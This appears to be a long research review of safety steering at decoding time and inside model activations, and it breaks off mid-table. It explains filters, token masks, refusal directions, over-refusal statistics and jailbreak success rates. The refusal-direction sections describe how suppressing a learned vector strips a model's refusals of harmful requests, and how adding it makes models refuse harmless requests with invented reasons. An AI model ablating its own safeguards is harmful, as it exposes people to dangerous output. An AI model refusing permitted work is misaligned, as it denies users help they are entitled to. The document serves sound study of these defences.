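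ARGS, from 2024, adds instead of multiplying. It scores each of the most probable candidates as its probability plus *w* times its value, and picks the highest. When *w* is 1, the scores are 1.00 for A, 1.20 for B and 1.05 for C, so it picks B. It would pick A if *w* were below 0.6, and C if *w* were above 4, even though the model gives C a probability of only 0.1.

Einbinder and colleagues propose value-filtered decoding, which drops every token whose value is below a threshold *c* and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If *c* is 0.5, the method drops A, B's probability becomes 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and C's becomes 0.25.

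| Token | Probability | Value | Controlled decoding, λ = 2 | ARGS score, w = 1 | Value filter, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.350 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 1.20 (chosen) | 0.75 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.175 | 1.05 | 0.25 |
| Chance of a safe answer | 61% | | 73% | 90% | 91% |

Ordinary requests are the more informative case for over-refusal. If the values of all the candidate tokens lie between 0.97 and 0.99, the filter changes nothing, so the user gets the answer the model would have written anyway. Controlled decoding at a strength of 2 still shifts the tokens' relative probabilities by up to 4%, which is tiny for one token but almost certain to produce a different text after a few hundred. ARGS always picks the token with the top score, which removes the randomness. In Einbinder and colleagues' tests, the rival methods altered every answer.

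In practice the filter computes values only for sampled tokens. The system draws one token from the original probabilities and keeps it if its value is high enough. Otherwise it draws 39 more and keeps the first that passes. If none does, it takes the one with the highest value.

### How often the filter changes a safe answer

Einbinder and colleagues call an intervention unnecessary when the filter rejects a token in an answer that would have ended safely. This category is broader than false blocks, because the altered answer may still be helpful. If the values are exact, there is a limit on how often the filter intervenes unnecessarily.

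If the unfiltered model answers a request safely 90% of the time, 1,000 answers will include 900 safe and 100 unsafe ones on average. With a threshold of 0.2, an answer has, by definition, more than an 80% chance of ending unsafe when its value first drops below the threshold. Among the answers that ever drop that low, unsafe ones must therefore outnumber safe ones by more than four to one. Since there are only 100 unsafe answers, at most 25 safe ones can drop below the threshold, or about 2.8% of the 900.

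In general, if *p* is the chance that the unfiltered answer to a request is safe, the share of safe answers that the filter disturbs is at most

c/(1 − c) × the average of (1 − p)/p

where the average runs over the requests behind the safe answers. With *p* at 0.9 and *c* at 0.2, this is 0.25 × 0.111, again 2.8%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 raises the limit to 11%.

The formal proof uses the current odds that the answer will end unsafe, divided by those odds at the start. This ratio begins at 1. Among answers that end safely, it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game: its expected next value always equals its current one. Jean Ville proved that such a quantity has at most a 1 in L chance of ever growing L-fold. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 9 and would have to reach 4 to 1, a 36-fold rise, for the value to fall below 0.2. The chance of this happening to an answer that ends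 safely is therefore at most 1/36, or about 2.8%.

The limit is very low when harm is rare, because the average in the formula, taken over a whole service, equals the share of unsafe answers divided by the share of safe ones. If ten answers in a million are unsafe and the threshold is 0.5, the filter should disturb at most about ten safe answers in a million, compared with about 500 false blocks in the earlier base-rate example. No real system comes close to this ideal, because the true values are unknown and estimates are wrong far more often than once in 100,000.

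### When the estimate is wrong

The counting argument holds only if a value of 0.2 means that 20% of such answers end safely. A trained network's estimates are not guaranteed to meet this condition. In Einbinder and colleagues' experiments, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of safe answers was between 13 and 20 percentage points. If the network gives 0.1 to chemistry answers that are almost always safe, the filter will repeatedly disturb them, and the formula no longer limits how many it disturbs.

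They fix this with the conformal approach that *ConformalGuard* applies to classifiers. The developer runs the unfiltered model on held-out prompts, keeps only the safe answers, and records the lowest estimated value each one reached at any token. The filter would have interfered with an answer only if its lowest value was below the threshold. With 860 safe answers and a target rate of 5%, the rule allows 42 of them to fall below the threshold, so the developer sets it at the 43rd lowest value.

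As with *ConformalGuard*, the guarantee depends on the mixture staying the same. It holds however bad the estimates are, but with a poor estimator, the estimates for safe answers often dip to low values, which forces the threshold down, so the method stops less harm. In the tests, the rate of unnecessary interventions followed the target closely.

Errors in the estimated values affect the filter and controlled decoding differently. In the three-token example, an error of up to 0.09 in any value doesn't change the filter's output, since A stays below 0.5 and the others stay above. Any such error would slightly change the probabilities under controlled decoding, shifting at most 9% of the total. But if A's value were estimated at 0.51 instead of 0.4, the filter would allow A at its full probability of 0.6. The filter is steadier when few tokens have values near the threshold.

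### What the filter achieved

Einbinder and colleagues tested three small open models, from Mistral, Meta and Google, on prompts from three public safety datasets. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of conversations in which people try to provoke an assistant, 84% of answers were harmless without steering. The filter raised this to 93.5% and controlled decoding to 90.5%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so chance could explain the gap between the methods. Chance could also explain the filter's lead on BeaverTails (92.5% against 88.5%). Its lead was large on PKU-SafeRLHF (93.5% against 79.5%), where 76% of answers were harmless without steering.

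Those figures depend on generous settings. The 93.5% on HH-RLHF comes from a target that lets the filter disturb up to 45% of already safe answers. The PKU-SafeRLHF result comes from a target of 85%. Controlled decoding ran at the mildest strength the researchers tried, chosen so that both methods would aim at a similar value. The filter's results on HH-RLHF at different targets show how its gains and drawbacks move together.

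| Target rate of unnecessary interventions | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Answers left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

At a target of 5%, the one closest to what a developer would accept, the filter did not improve safety, but it still changed about 17% of the answers. Safe answers can account for only about four of those 17 percentage points, so the filter seems to have changed most of the unsafe answers and made hardly any of them safe. A low threshold would explain this, because an answer that just clears it is still likely to end in harm.

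The researchers' examples include both good and bad repairs. Asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the unfiltered model gave advice on planning a heist, while the filtered one wrote about learning to appraise jewellery. Asked about manipulating people emotionally, the unfiltered model gave a warning, while the filtered one went on to describe the tactics.

All these percentages depend on the judgement of one small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It supplied the safety labels for training the value network and then judged the finished answers, so the filter learned to favour answers that the same model would label safe. On a sample of 280 answers, the researchers agreed with its safety labels in 91.4% of cases. An error rate of about 9% is large compared with improvements of five to ten points.

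The judge's instructions also affect what counts as unnecessary. They tell it to label an answer unsafe if it gives usable detail about criminals' tactics, even for education or prevention, or if it quotes a slur to say that the word is offensive. A filter trained on these labels would steer away from a good lesson on fraud prevention, and the experiment would count that as a success. The helpfulness scores, however, overstate the loss from filtering, because the judge had to mark an answer as helpful if it gave a would-be criminal what he asked for, and as unhelpful if it explained how to prevent the crime instead. Part of the fall in helpfulness therefore comes from the filter working as intended.

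### Choosing among whole continuations

A system can also apply the same idea to longer pieces of text. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Safe Beam Search. The researchers inserted a special warning tag at 5% of positions in the harmful passages of the pretraining text, so that the model learned to expect the tag near harmful content. At run time, the system keeps several partial answers going at once and checks, for each possible extension, the probability the model assigns to the tag as the next token. It discards the half with the highest probabilities and keeps the most fluent of the rest.

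The search therefore needs no separate classifier. But it always discards half the candidates, because it ranks them against each other and has no threshold. On a harmless question, it will discard good continuations because of meaningless differences in a tiny probability.

Jailbreaks and other harmful requests succeeded 38.8% of the time against a model with standard pretraining and 8.4% of the time against the full system. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because the full system also includes the tag, filtered and rewritten training data, synthetic refusals and moral lessons. The tests followed a further round of training on maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. Maini and colleagues contradict themselves on over-refusal, conceding a modest loss of helpfulness in their introduction but reporting none in their results, which are based on 300 harmless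 requests about controversial subjects.

Every method that picks among the model's own candidates can fail when a jailbreak makes safe continuations very improbable, because the system may never draw one. If each draw has a 10% chance of being safe, 20 draws will include at least one safe continuation 88% of the time, but if the chance is 0.1%, that falls to 2%. The tests of value filtering didn't cover this case, because they used provocative prompts but no jailbreaks.

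Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, studied models that accept images and write out their reasoning before they answer. Their system, SafeThink, scores each reasoning step with a separate safety model. When a step scores below a threshold, the system discards it, adds the phrase "Wait, think safely" and lets the model try again. Under attack, even the safest of 20 steps sampled without the phrase scored below the threshold, but with the phrase two samples were enough to reach it.

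SafeThink cut the attack success rate from 63.33% to 5.74% on one model and from 69.07% to 5.65% on another. Steering only the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough, much as SafeDecoding needed to intervene only on the first tokens. Accuracy on MathVista, a set of maths questions about images, went from 65.20% to 65.00%, which is good evidence that the method preserves ordinary reasoning. MathVista is a poor test of how the method handles harmless questions on sensitive subjects, because a maths problem would rarely trigger the safety model.

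Xu, Zhang and colleagues measured that with their own system, SafeSpec, which also discards and redraws text. A small model drafts the answer one passage at a time, and a large model checks each passage for quality and safety. If a passage looks unsafe, the system deletes it, inserts a reminder to refuse if the text is harmful, draws 20 new versions from the small model and keeps the safest. Attacks on the larger Qwen3 model succeeded 44% of the time without the reminder, 27% with the reminder but only one draw, and 7% with the reminder and 20 draws.

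They then replaced the redrawing with a plain refusal whenever the safety check fired. Attacks succeeded only 1% of the time, but the model refused 73% of the safe XSTest questions, compared with 10% when it redrew. Both versions used the same detector, so its many false alarms caused far fewer refusals when they led to redrawing. However, XSTest counts only refusals, and the 63-point difference includes answers that the system interrupted and redrew. Some of those may be vaguer or less accurate than the originals, and the test would still score them as answered.

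## Banned strings, grammars and schemas

A hard constraint drops a token when a written rule forbids it, whereas value-filtered decoding drops a token when a network estimates that the answer would probably end badly. The rule may be a list of banned phrases, a grammar that describes every valid program in some language, or a schema that lists the fields of a form and the values each may take. Applying a rule requires no estimate, so a hard constraint can give firmer guarantees than a classifier, but only about things that a rule can describe.

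### How a token mask works

Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe the usual procedure. A program called a completion engine keeps track of the text so far. Before each new token, it checks which tokens in the vocabulary could come next without breaking the rule, and marks those 1 and all others 0. This list of ones and zeros is the mask. The system sets the probability of every token marked 0 to zero, rescales the rest and draws one:

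P′(x) = P(x)/Z if token *x* is allowed, and 0 otherwise

Here Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. The engine then adds the new token to its record and computes the next mask. According to *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026), this is now a standard part of the software that runs language models.

Suppose an office assistant has to reply in JSON, a format of named fields that other programs can read. Its schema has one field, "action", with three permitted values: "read_calendar", "list_files" and "ask_user". The developer deliberately left out "read_mail". A user asks for a summary of today's email.

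The engine forces the opening of the JSON object, up to the start of the value. The model then gives "read" a probability of .60, "list" .25, "search" .10 and "ask" .05. No permitted action starts with "search", so the mask removes it. The remaining probabilities sum to Z = .90, and dividing by Z raises them to .67, .28 and .06. The system draws "read". Without the mask, the model would continue with "_mail" 95% of the time and "_calendar" 5% of the time. The mask removes "_mail", so "_calendar" gets a probability of 1, and the engine closes the object.

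The assistant can't read the user's mail, as the developer intended. But it reads the calendar 67% of the time, which the unconstrained model would have done only 3% of the time (.60 × .05). The mask allowed "read" because one permitted action starts with that word, regardless of how likely the model was to complete that action. If the system instead sampled the three permitted actions in proportion to the model's probability for each complete action, it would read the calendar only 9% of the time, list files 76% of the time and ask the user 15% of the time. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls token masking myopic for this reason. Sampling exactly from the distribution over complete permitted outputs takes too much computation for real grammars, so researchers approximate it.

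### What a mask can and can't guarantee

If the engine is exact, every finished text obeys the rule. *Decode-Time Grammars* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't guarantee that the model will finish or that the text will make sense. Text can also obey the rule and still contain errors that the rule doesn't exclude. In one of the paper's examples, a grammar required a name at a certain point in a program but allowed 32,451 different tokens to begin it, and a small model invented a name that didn't exist.

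The system builds the rule as the model writes, so the model can use only names the program has already declared. It also limits database columns and command-line options to those that exist, so the model can't produce an unsupported command. The share of database queries whose results matched the reference answer rose from 76% to 100%. Output was on average 17.3% slower than without constraints.

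Maninger and colleagues got a similar result for calls to web services such as Slack and Google Calendar. They translated each service's published specification into a rule, which eliminated calls with illegal addresses, methods or arguments. On their synthetic test set, correctness rose by an average of 143% or 209% over the same models without the rules, depending on how much of the call the prompt already contained.

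Constrained decoding is useful for safety when it limits an agent to a closed list of tool calls. If every call goes through a schema with no "delete" action, the agent can't issue a "delete" call, however a user words the request. A classifier could only make the call unlikely. But the mask doesn't control what the agent uses its allowed actions for. A call to "list_files" may be the first step of a theft, and if "ask_user" has a message field that accepts any string, the message can be a threat as well as a polite question. A developer who worries about the content of that field still needs a response classifier to check it.

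Banning words doesn't solve this, because people can express most harmful ideas without any particular word. Gehman and colleagues' ban on profanities and slurs, for example, barely reduced toxic text. Bans also block harmless uses of the same words, as a ChatGPT filter did very publicly in 2024.

### The "David Mayer" filter

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT showed an error message and ended the conversation whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed three more, Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and attributed the behaviour to a hard-coded filter between the model and the user. The names caused no trouble for developers using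 the model through OpenAI's API, which suggests that the model itself was not the cause.

OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. Mind Matters quotes TechCrunch's account of another statement, in which the company said the tools were internal privacy tools and that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. OpenAI fixed the error for "David Mayer" within days, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that other names still triggered it.

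OpenAI didn't explain the remaining names to Ars Technica, which plausibly suggested that the blocks followed complaints about false statements by ChatGPT. Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower in the case. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements, and Ars Technica thinks this may have been the first such block. Turley had also written about false accusations that ChatGPT made against him.

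If that is right, the filter had a reasonable purpose, to stop false claims about particular people, but it crudely matched only their names. It therefore also blocked true statements about them and any mention of other people with the same names. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil called David Mayer. Adjusting a threshold could not have fixed this, because a string match produces no score.

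A token mask would have kept the conversation going, but it might have done more harm by putting a wrong name in the class list. Suppose the model writes "Mayer" as two tokens, "May" and "er". If the mask forbids "May" after "David", it also blocks legitimate mentions of a pupil called David May. If it forbids only "er" after "David May", the model has to continue from there, and the teacher gets the wrong name. Users found the real filter quickly because it failed so visibly.

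### Rules for secure code

Hard constraints suit programming better, since many security flaws come from a known unsafe function or a missing check. In *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) wrote such rules by hand for CodeGuard+, their set of 91 programming tasks in C, C++ and Python. Some rules ban a phrase, and others require one, such as a check that an array index is within the array, or the function "snprintf", which limits how much text it writes, instead of "sprintf", which doesn't.

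The method builds several partial programs at once. At each step it extends them with sampled tokens, excluding any that could lead to a banned phrase, and also creates versions with the next piece of a required phrase forced in. It then keeps the most probable candidates, including some at each stage of completing the required phrases. If a finished program still breaks the rules, the system tries again, up to 100 times per task.

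Tests checked whether each program worked, and two automatic analysers looked for flaws. The table compares the method with the same kind of sampling without rules.

| Model | Working code, no rules | Working code, with rules | Working and secure, no rules | Working and secure, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 2.7 billion parameters | 61.4% | 61.1% | 33.8% | 51.3% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 77.6% | 70.8% | 46.1% | 59.6% |
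| CodeGemma, 7 billion | 78.4% | 76.2% | 50.5% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 82.2% | 72.2% | 49.9% | 58.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder, 33 billion | 80.7% | 71.9% | 46.6% | 58.0% |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion | 81.7% | 69.8% | 49.0% | 60.9% |

With the rules, every model wrote more code that was both working and secure. GPT-4 without rules wrote such code 47.5% of the time, less often than any of these models with rules. The larger models also wrote a good deal less working code. With CodeLlama, the share of programs that worked but had a flaw fell by about 24 percentage points, from 32.7% to 9.0%. The share of working, secure programs rose by half that amount, and the share of all working programs fell by the other half.

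These results overstate how well the method works, because the researchers wrote the rules for the test tasks themselves, knowing which flaw each task was likely to provoke. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) tested it on CWEval, a broader benchmark with more than 100 tasks in five languages. The share of code that both worked and was secure rose only from 13.6% to 15.9% with one model and from 16.8% to 19.2% with another. They also noticed that the system returns no code if the required phrases are missing, which a programmer with a harmless request would experience as a refusal.

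*AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic theorem prover rather than key phrases. As a model writes C, the prover checks whether the program can still be completed without dividing by zero, using a null pointer or reading a variable that has no value yet. Whether a token is allowed therefore depends on the code before it. In one example, the system allowed a token that reads from an array because an earlier line checked that the array existed, and blocked the same token when the researchers deleted that line.

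Between 21.7% and 25.4% of the proof checks hit a five-second limit without an answer. The system can then reject the token, which blocks some safe code, or accept it unproven and rely on a later check. Maghera and colleagues accepted these tokens, but their system couldn't backtrack when a later check failed, and some openings left the model with no safe way to finish. They judged the results by examining the output, so the study doesn't show how much safer the programs became.

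*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports that leading coding agents still wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in one benchmark. Kadam also compared 66 published techniques of many kinds for improving generated code, using one current model. The techniques aimed at security reduced warnings from flaw detectors far more often than they increased the share of code that was both working and secure. A rule that removes a warning may therefore only have made the program do less. Only one of the 66 techniques clearly did better than generating several programs and keeping the best, which is about as many as chance would produce.

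### What a forced format does to answers

Rules about format are much more common than rules about security, and they can make ordinary answers worse. Lee and colleagues measured this with ten models on maths, science, logic and writing. They compared free answers with answers to a prompt that asked for a format such as JSON, with and without a mask to enforce it. For the six open models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the newer closed models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format. Letting a model answer freely and then convert its answer to the format recovered most of the lost accuracy.

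*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the reverse. Asking for JSON made little difference, but enforcing it lowered one model's score by 1.2 points, another's by 4.4 and that of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters by 25.3. *The Format Tax* also found some large losses that its averages don't show. GPT-5.4 nano did slightly better than in free text when it was only asked for a format, but 15.9 points worse on average when the format was enforced, mostly because of formats other than JSON. The loss seems to depend so much on the model and the format that a developer has to measure it for the exact combination in use.

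Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that masks are blamed too much. With the same prompt and expected format, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding on the eleven open models they tested. They also prove that a mask can't make the correct answer less likely if the rule permits that answer and the reasoning before it stays the same, because each step divides the probability of an allowed token by Z, which is at most 1.

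The office assistant is an example of what the proof does not rule out. If asking the user was the right response, the mask raised its probability from 5% to 5.6%, as the theorem guarantees, but it also raised the probability of the pointless calendar check from 3% to 67%. If reading the mail was right, the rule excluded the right response and cut its probability from 57% to zero. In the first case, a program that would have rejected most of the unconstrained model's replies as invalid now accepts a wrong one.

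*The Constraint Tax* (2026) calls this outcome "wrong answer, valid schema" and describes it as a particular risk with small models. It also happens with large ones. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none filled in more than 80.4% of the values correctly. In tests with three models, enforcing the schema changed the accuracy of the values by between −0.7 and +3.3 points.

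Commercial services also limit which schemas they accept. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all use constrained decoding. Each supported only part of the JSON Schema standard, and none produced a valid result for a form with 369 fields.

### Where a refusal goes

A refusal is normally a sentence written for a person, so a program that expects a JSON object with a recipe's name and cooking time can't use it. If the refusal ended up in the name field, the program might store "I can't help with that" as the name of a dish.

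OpenAI's structured outputs avoid this by returning refusals in a separate "refusal" field, outside the object that the schema describes. The developer's program can check that field first and show the user a message instead of trying to read a recipe. This also makes over-refusal easier to measure, since counting replies with a filled refusal field is more reliable than searching the text for apologies. The developer still has to find out which refusals were mistakes.

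A developer can do something similar inside the schema by adding a value such as "cannot_answer" to the permitted list, which also lets the model report that a harmless request fits none of the other options. Format constraints can interfere with a model's own refusals, so developers should test how often the model refuses both with the schema and in ordinary chat.

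## Steering refusal inside the model: Arditi et al. (2024) and later work

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied trained refusal in open chat models. They showed that adding one vector to a running model's activations can cause over-refusal by making the model refuse harmless requests. They used classifiers only to grade the models' answers, and did not test response classifiers or constrained decoding as safeguards. Later researchers tried the same kind of activation steering as a safeguard.

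### Finding one direction per model

A chat model reads the user's instruction inside a template, which adds a few tokens to mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Arditi and colleagues recorded the activations at these closing tokens, when the model has read the whole request and is about to answer. They did this for 128 harmful instructions from public collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca. At each layer and each closing token, they averaged the activations over each group and subtracted one average from the other:

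r = (average for harmful instructions) − (average for harmless instructions)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If the harmful average is (2, 5, 1) and the harmless average is (2, 1, 1.5), the difference *r* is (0, 4, −0.5). The two averages have the same first number and differ mostly in the second. Adding *r* to a question about yoga with activations of (3, 0.5, 2) would move it to (3, 4.5, 1.5). Its first number would still differ from that of other requests, but its second would now be close to the harmful average.

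This produces 160 candidates for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which has 32 layers and five closing tokens. The researchers tested each candidate on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, and kept the one that had the most effect on refusal of the harmful ones. Adding it also had to make refusal of the harmless instructions more likely than not, suppressing it had to leave the model's behaviour on them almost unchanged, and it had to come from the first 80% of the layers. The last rule excluded directions that merely control particular output words, such as "I" in "I cannot".

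They repeated this for 13 models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Each model got its own direction, taken from a layer between about a quarter and three-quarters of the way through the network.

### Making models refuse harmless requests

To test an effect relevant to over-refusal, Arditi and colleagues gave each model 100 other harmless instructions from Alpaca. They added the model's refusal direction to the activations at every token of the instruction and the answer, but only at the layer the direction came from. They kept the direction at its full length, which is the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. The models always chose the most probable next token. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained any of twelve phrases such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "I cannot".

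Adding the vector made the models refuse even harmless instructions, which they seldom refused without it. When asked for three benefits of yoga, for example, Gemma 7B replied that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". It refused to explain a machine learning algorithm in one sentence, saying that people can use such algorithms maliciously, and refused to write an essay on lowering the voting age, saying that voting "should not be encouraged or promoted". It also refused to list present continuous verbs, saying this would be "illegal and unethical".

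Nothing in a list of verbs is illegal, so a model can refuse a harmless request. The model's explanation is also poor evidence of why it refused. The added vector caused the refusal, and the model then wrote a reason to fit it, much as it would continue any text that began with an apology. Developers who investigate over-refusal by reading models' stated reasons could easily be misled.

The strength of the effect varied a lot between models. When choosing directions, the researchers measured the log-odds that an answer's first token would be one that typically opens a refusal. With the direction added, the average over the 32 harmless validation instructions was 7.7 for Llama 3 8B, which corresponds to a probability above 99.9%. It was 1.1 (about 75%) for Qwen 7B and 0.13 (about 53%) for Llama 3 70B, whose direction barely passed the check. The researchers did not select for the direction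 that induced the most refusals, so a different candidate might have worked better on Llama 3 70B.

The researchers had also used the check to reject any direction that failed to induce refusal. The result on the 100 new instructions therefore shows that a suitable direction exists and works on other requests, but not that any difference between two averages would do the same. The first demonstration was also in English, as *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, points out.

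Steering a single token may be enough to start a refusal. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) reproduced the steering on Llama 3 8B and describes refusal and compliance as two basins, regions of activation space where activations tend to stay. Steering only the first token of the answer to a harmless request moved the activation into the refusal basin. SafeDecoding likewise needs to change only the first two tokens, and it turns harmless answers into refusals in the same way.

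Ordinary over-refusal could plausibly work like the experiment. When a user asks how to kill a Python process, the word "kill" could push the activations some way along the refusal direction without any steering. These results don't prove that it does, because the researchers added the vector themselves. To test the explanation, researchers had to look at requests that models wrongly refuse on their own.

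### One direction or several

Arditi et al. claim in their title that a single direction mediates refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They started from a random vector instead of a difference between averages, and adjusted it little by little until adding it made the model refuse harmless instructions and suppressing it stopped refusals without changing the answers to harmless instructions.

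They then searched for groups of such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. A group forms a cone, which in two dimensions is the wedge between two vectors, and every direction inside it should control refusal. They tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it at random. All the models had working cones of up to five dimensions, although more of the sampled directions worked badly as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones than smaller Qwen models.

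Two directions at right angles can still affect each other, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also searched for directions that stay unchanged in the model's activations when the others are suppressed. They found several, each with less effect than the one before. Suppressing several at once affected refusal more than suppressing one, which is evidence that they are different parts of the mechanism, not copies of one part.

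This shows that several directions *can* control refusal, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses them all. A search in a space of thousands of dimensions may find vectors that force a given output but play no part in the model's usual decision. The researchers checked one of their independent directions and found that some text inputs do change the model's activation along it. They also trained all the directions to produce the same target answers, which they had generated with the original averaging method. They acknowledge that this may limit how different the directions can be.

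On XSTest, at any given level of false refusal, the model refused more of the harmful requests with their direction than with the averaged one.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared types of refusal and reached a different result. They computed an averaged direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too vague to answer and the harmless questions in XSTest. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. Safety refusals resembled each other more than they resembled refusals of vague or impossible requests.

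For the steering test, Joad and colleagues chose 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group. Steering along any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates together until the model refused nearly everything. They compare this to a single control knob. The choice of direction mostly affected how the model refused, for instance by citing a policy or by asking for missing details.

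*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared directions for refusing unsafe requests with directions for refusing when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Both raised the refusal rate on prompts the models otherwise accepted, and each tended to produce its own kind of explanation. The effect was strongest in Llama models and weakest in Gemma, even though Arditi and colleagues had found their Gemma models among the easiest to push into refusing. The two studies may have used different model versions, layers and steering strengths, so a developer can't assume that one model's results will apply to another.

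The two positions are compatible. Wollschläger and colleagues improved the trade-off by optimising a direction for it, while Joad and colleagues found no improvement from averaging over different kinds of refusal. For a developer, the number of directions matters less than whether any of them raises refusals of harmful requests without raising refusals of harmless ones, and simple averages don't seem to. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) argues that successful steering with an added vector doesn't show that a single direction reliably controls refusal, and says the number of directions is still unclear. Models that reason in writing before they answer may also be harder to steer, since *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that this reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal.

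### Harmless inside, refused anyway

The method of Arditi and colleagues can't separate harm from refusal, because the model refuses their harmful instructions and accepts their harmless ones. The difference between the average activations on the two sets could represent either. They found some evidence that it represents harm. In four models, activations on harmful instructions already pointed along this direction before chat training, when the models did not refuse anything. Safety training may therefore teach the model to refuse based on a distinction it had already learned.

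In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmless requests that a model refuses and harmful requests that it accepts, using Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At the last token of the instruction, wrongly refused requests had activations close to those of other harmless requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer, their activations were similar to those of refused harmful requests.

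The model therefore contained the information that the request was harmless but refused anyway. This fits the idea that surface features such as the word "kill" can trigger a refusal even when the rest of the question makes the meaning clear. It also suggests that some over-refusal does not come from misunderstanding the request, so a larger model with better understanding might not fix it.

Zhao and colleagues then extracted one direction for harmfulness from the instruction's last token and another for refusal from the template's last token. On Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made the model refuse up to 94% of them, depending on the layer, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective at causing refusals on the other two models. The two directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity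 of about 0.1 on Llama 2.

To tell the harmfulness and refusal directions apart, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. In tests on Qwen2 with harmless requests, steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but steering towards refusal left it at "No". This suggests that the refusal direction didn't make the requests seem dangerous to the model. However, "No" is also a typical way to begin a refusal, so a push towards refusal words could keep the answer at "No" even if the model's assessment had changed. The switch to "Certainly" is stronger evidence, because a simple push towards refusing would not produce it.

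*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which studied a small model, also found little information about content in the refusal direction. It broke the direction into features such as hedging, politeness, official-sounding language and apology, none of which detects a particular topic. However, it compared refusals with wrong answers rather than harmful requests with harmless ones, so safety refusals may work differently.

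If the harmfulness signal is more reliable than the refusal, a safeguard could read that signal directly. Zhao and colleagues built an input classifier, Latent Guard, which checks whether a request's activations are closer to the average of 100 harmful examples or of 100 harmless ones. Like a linear probe, it needs no second model. On harmless XSTest questions that each model had wrongly refused, it classified 100% correctly for Llama 2, 78.5% for Llama 3 and 91.6% for Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate model with 8 billion parameters, classified 84.4%, 50% and 50% of the same questions correctly. But on harmful requests that the models had accepted, Latent Guard detected 93.9% for Llama 2 and only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. Replacing a newer model's refusals with this signal would recover many harmless answers but also let through many harmful requests.

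### A vector for false refusals

In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove false refusals while keeping the true ones. They used the averaging method to find a false-refusal vector, but replaced the harmful instructions with 128 harmless requests that look harmful and that the model tended to refuse, taken from the hard part of OR-Bench.

Suppressing the vector for false refusals in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 stopped the model from refusing any of the OR-Bench test questions, but it also raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 2.3% to 46.1%. The vector evidently overlapped with the one for true refusals, so the researchers subtracted the overlapping part and suppressed only what was left. The model then complied with about 3% of harmful requests.

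The table shows the results for five models. The harmful requests are the 100 in JailbreakBench, a public test set.

| Model | OR-Bench questions answered, before | After | Harmful requests answered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
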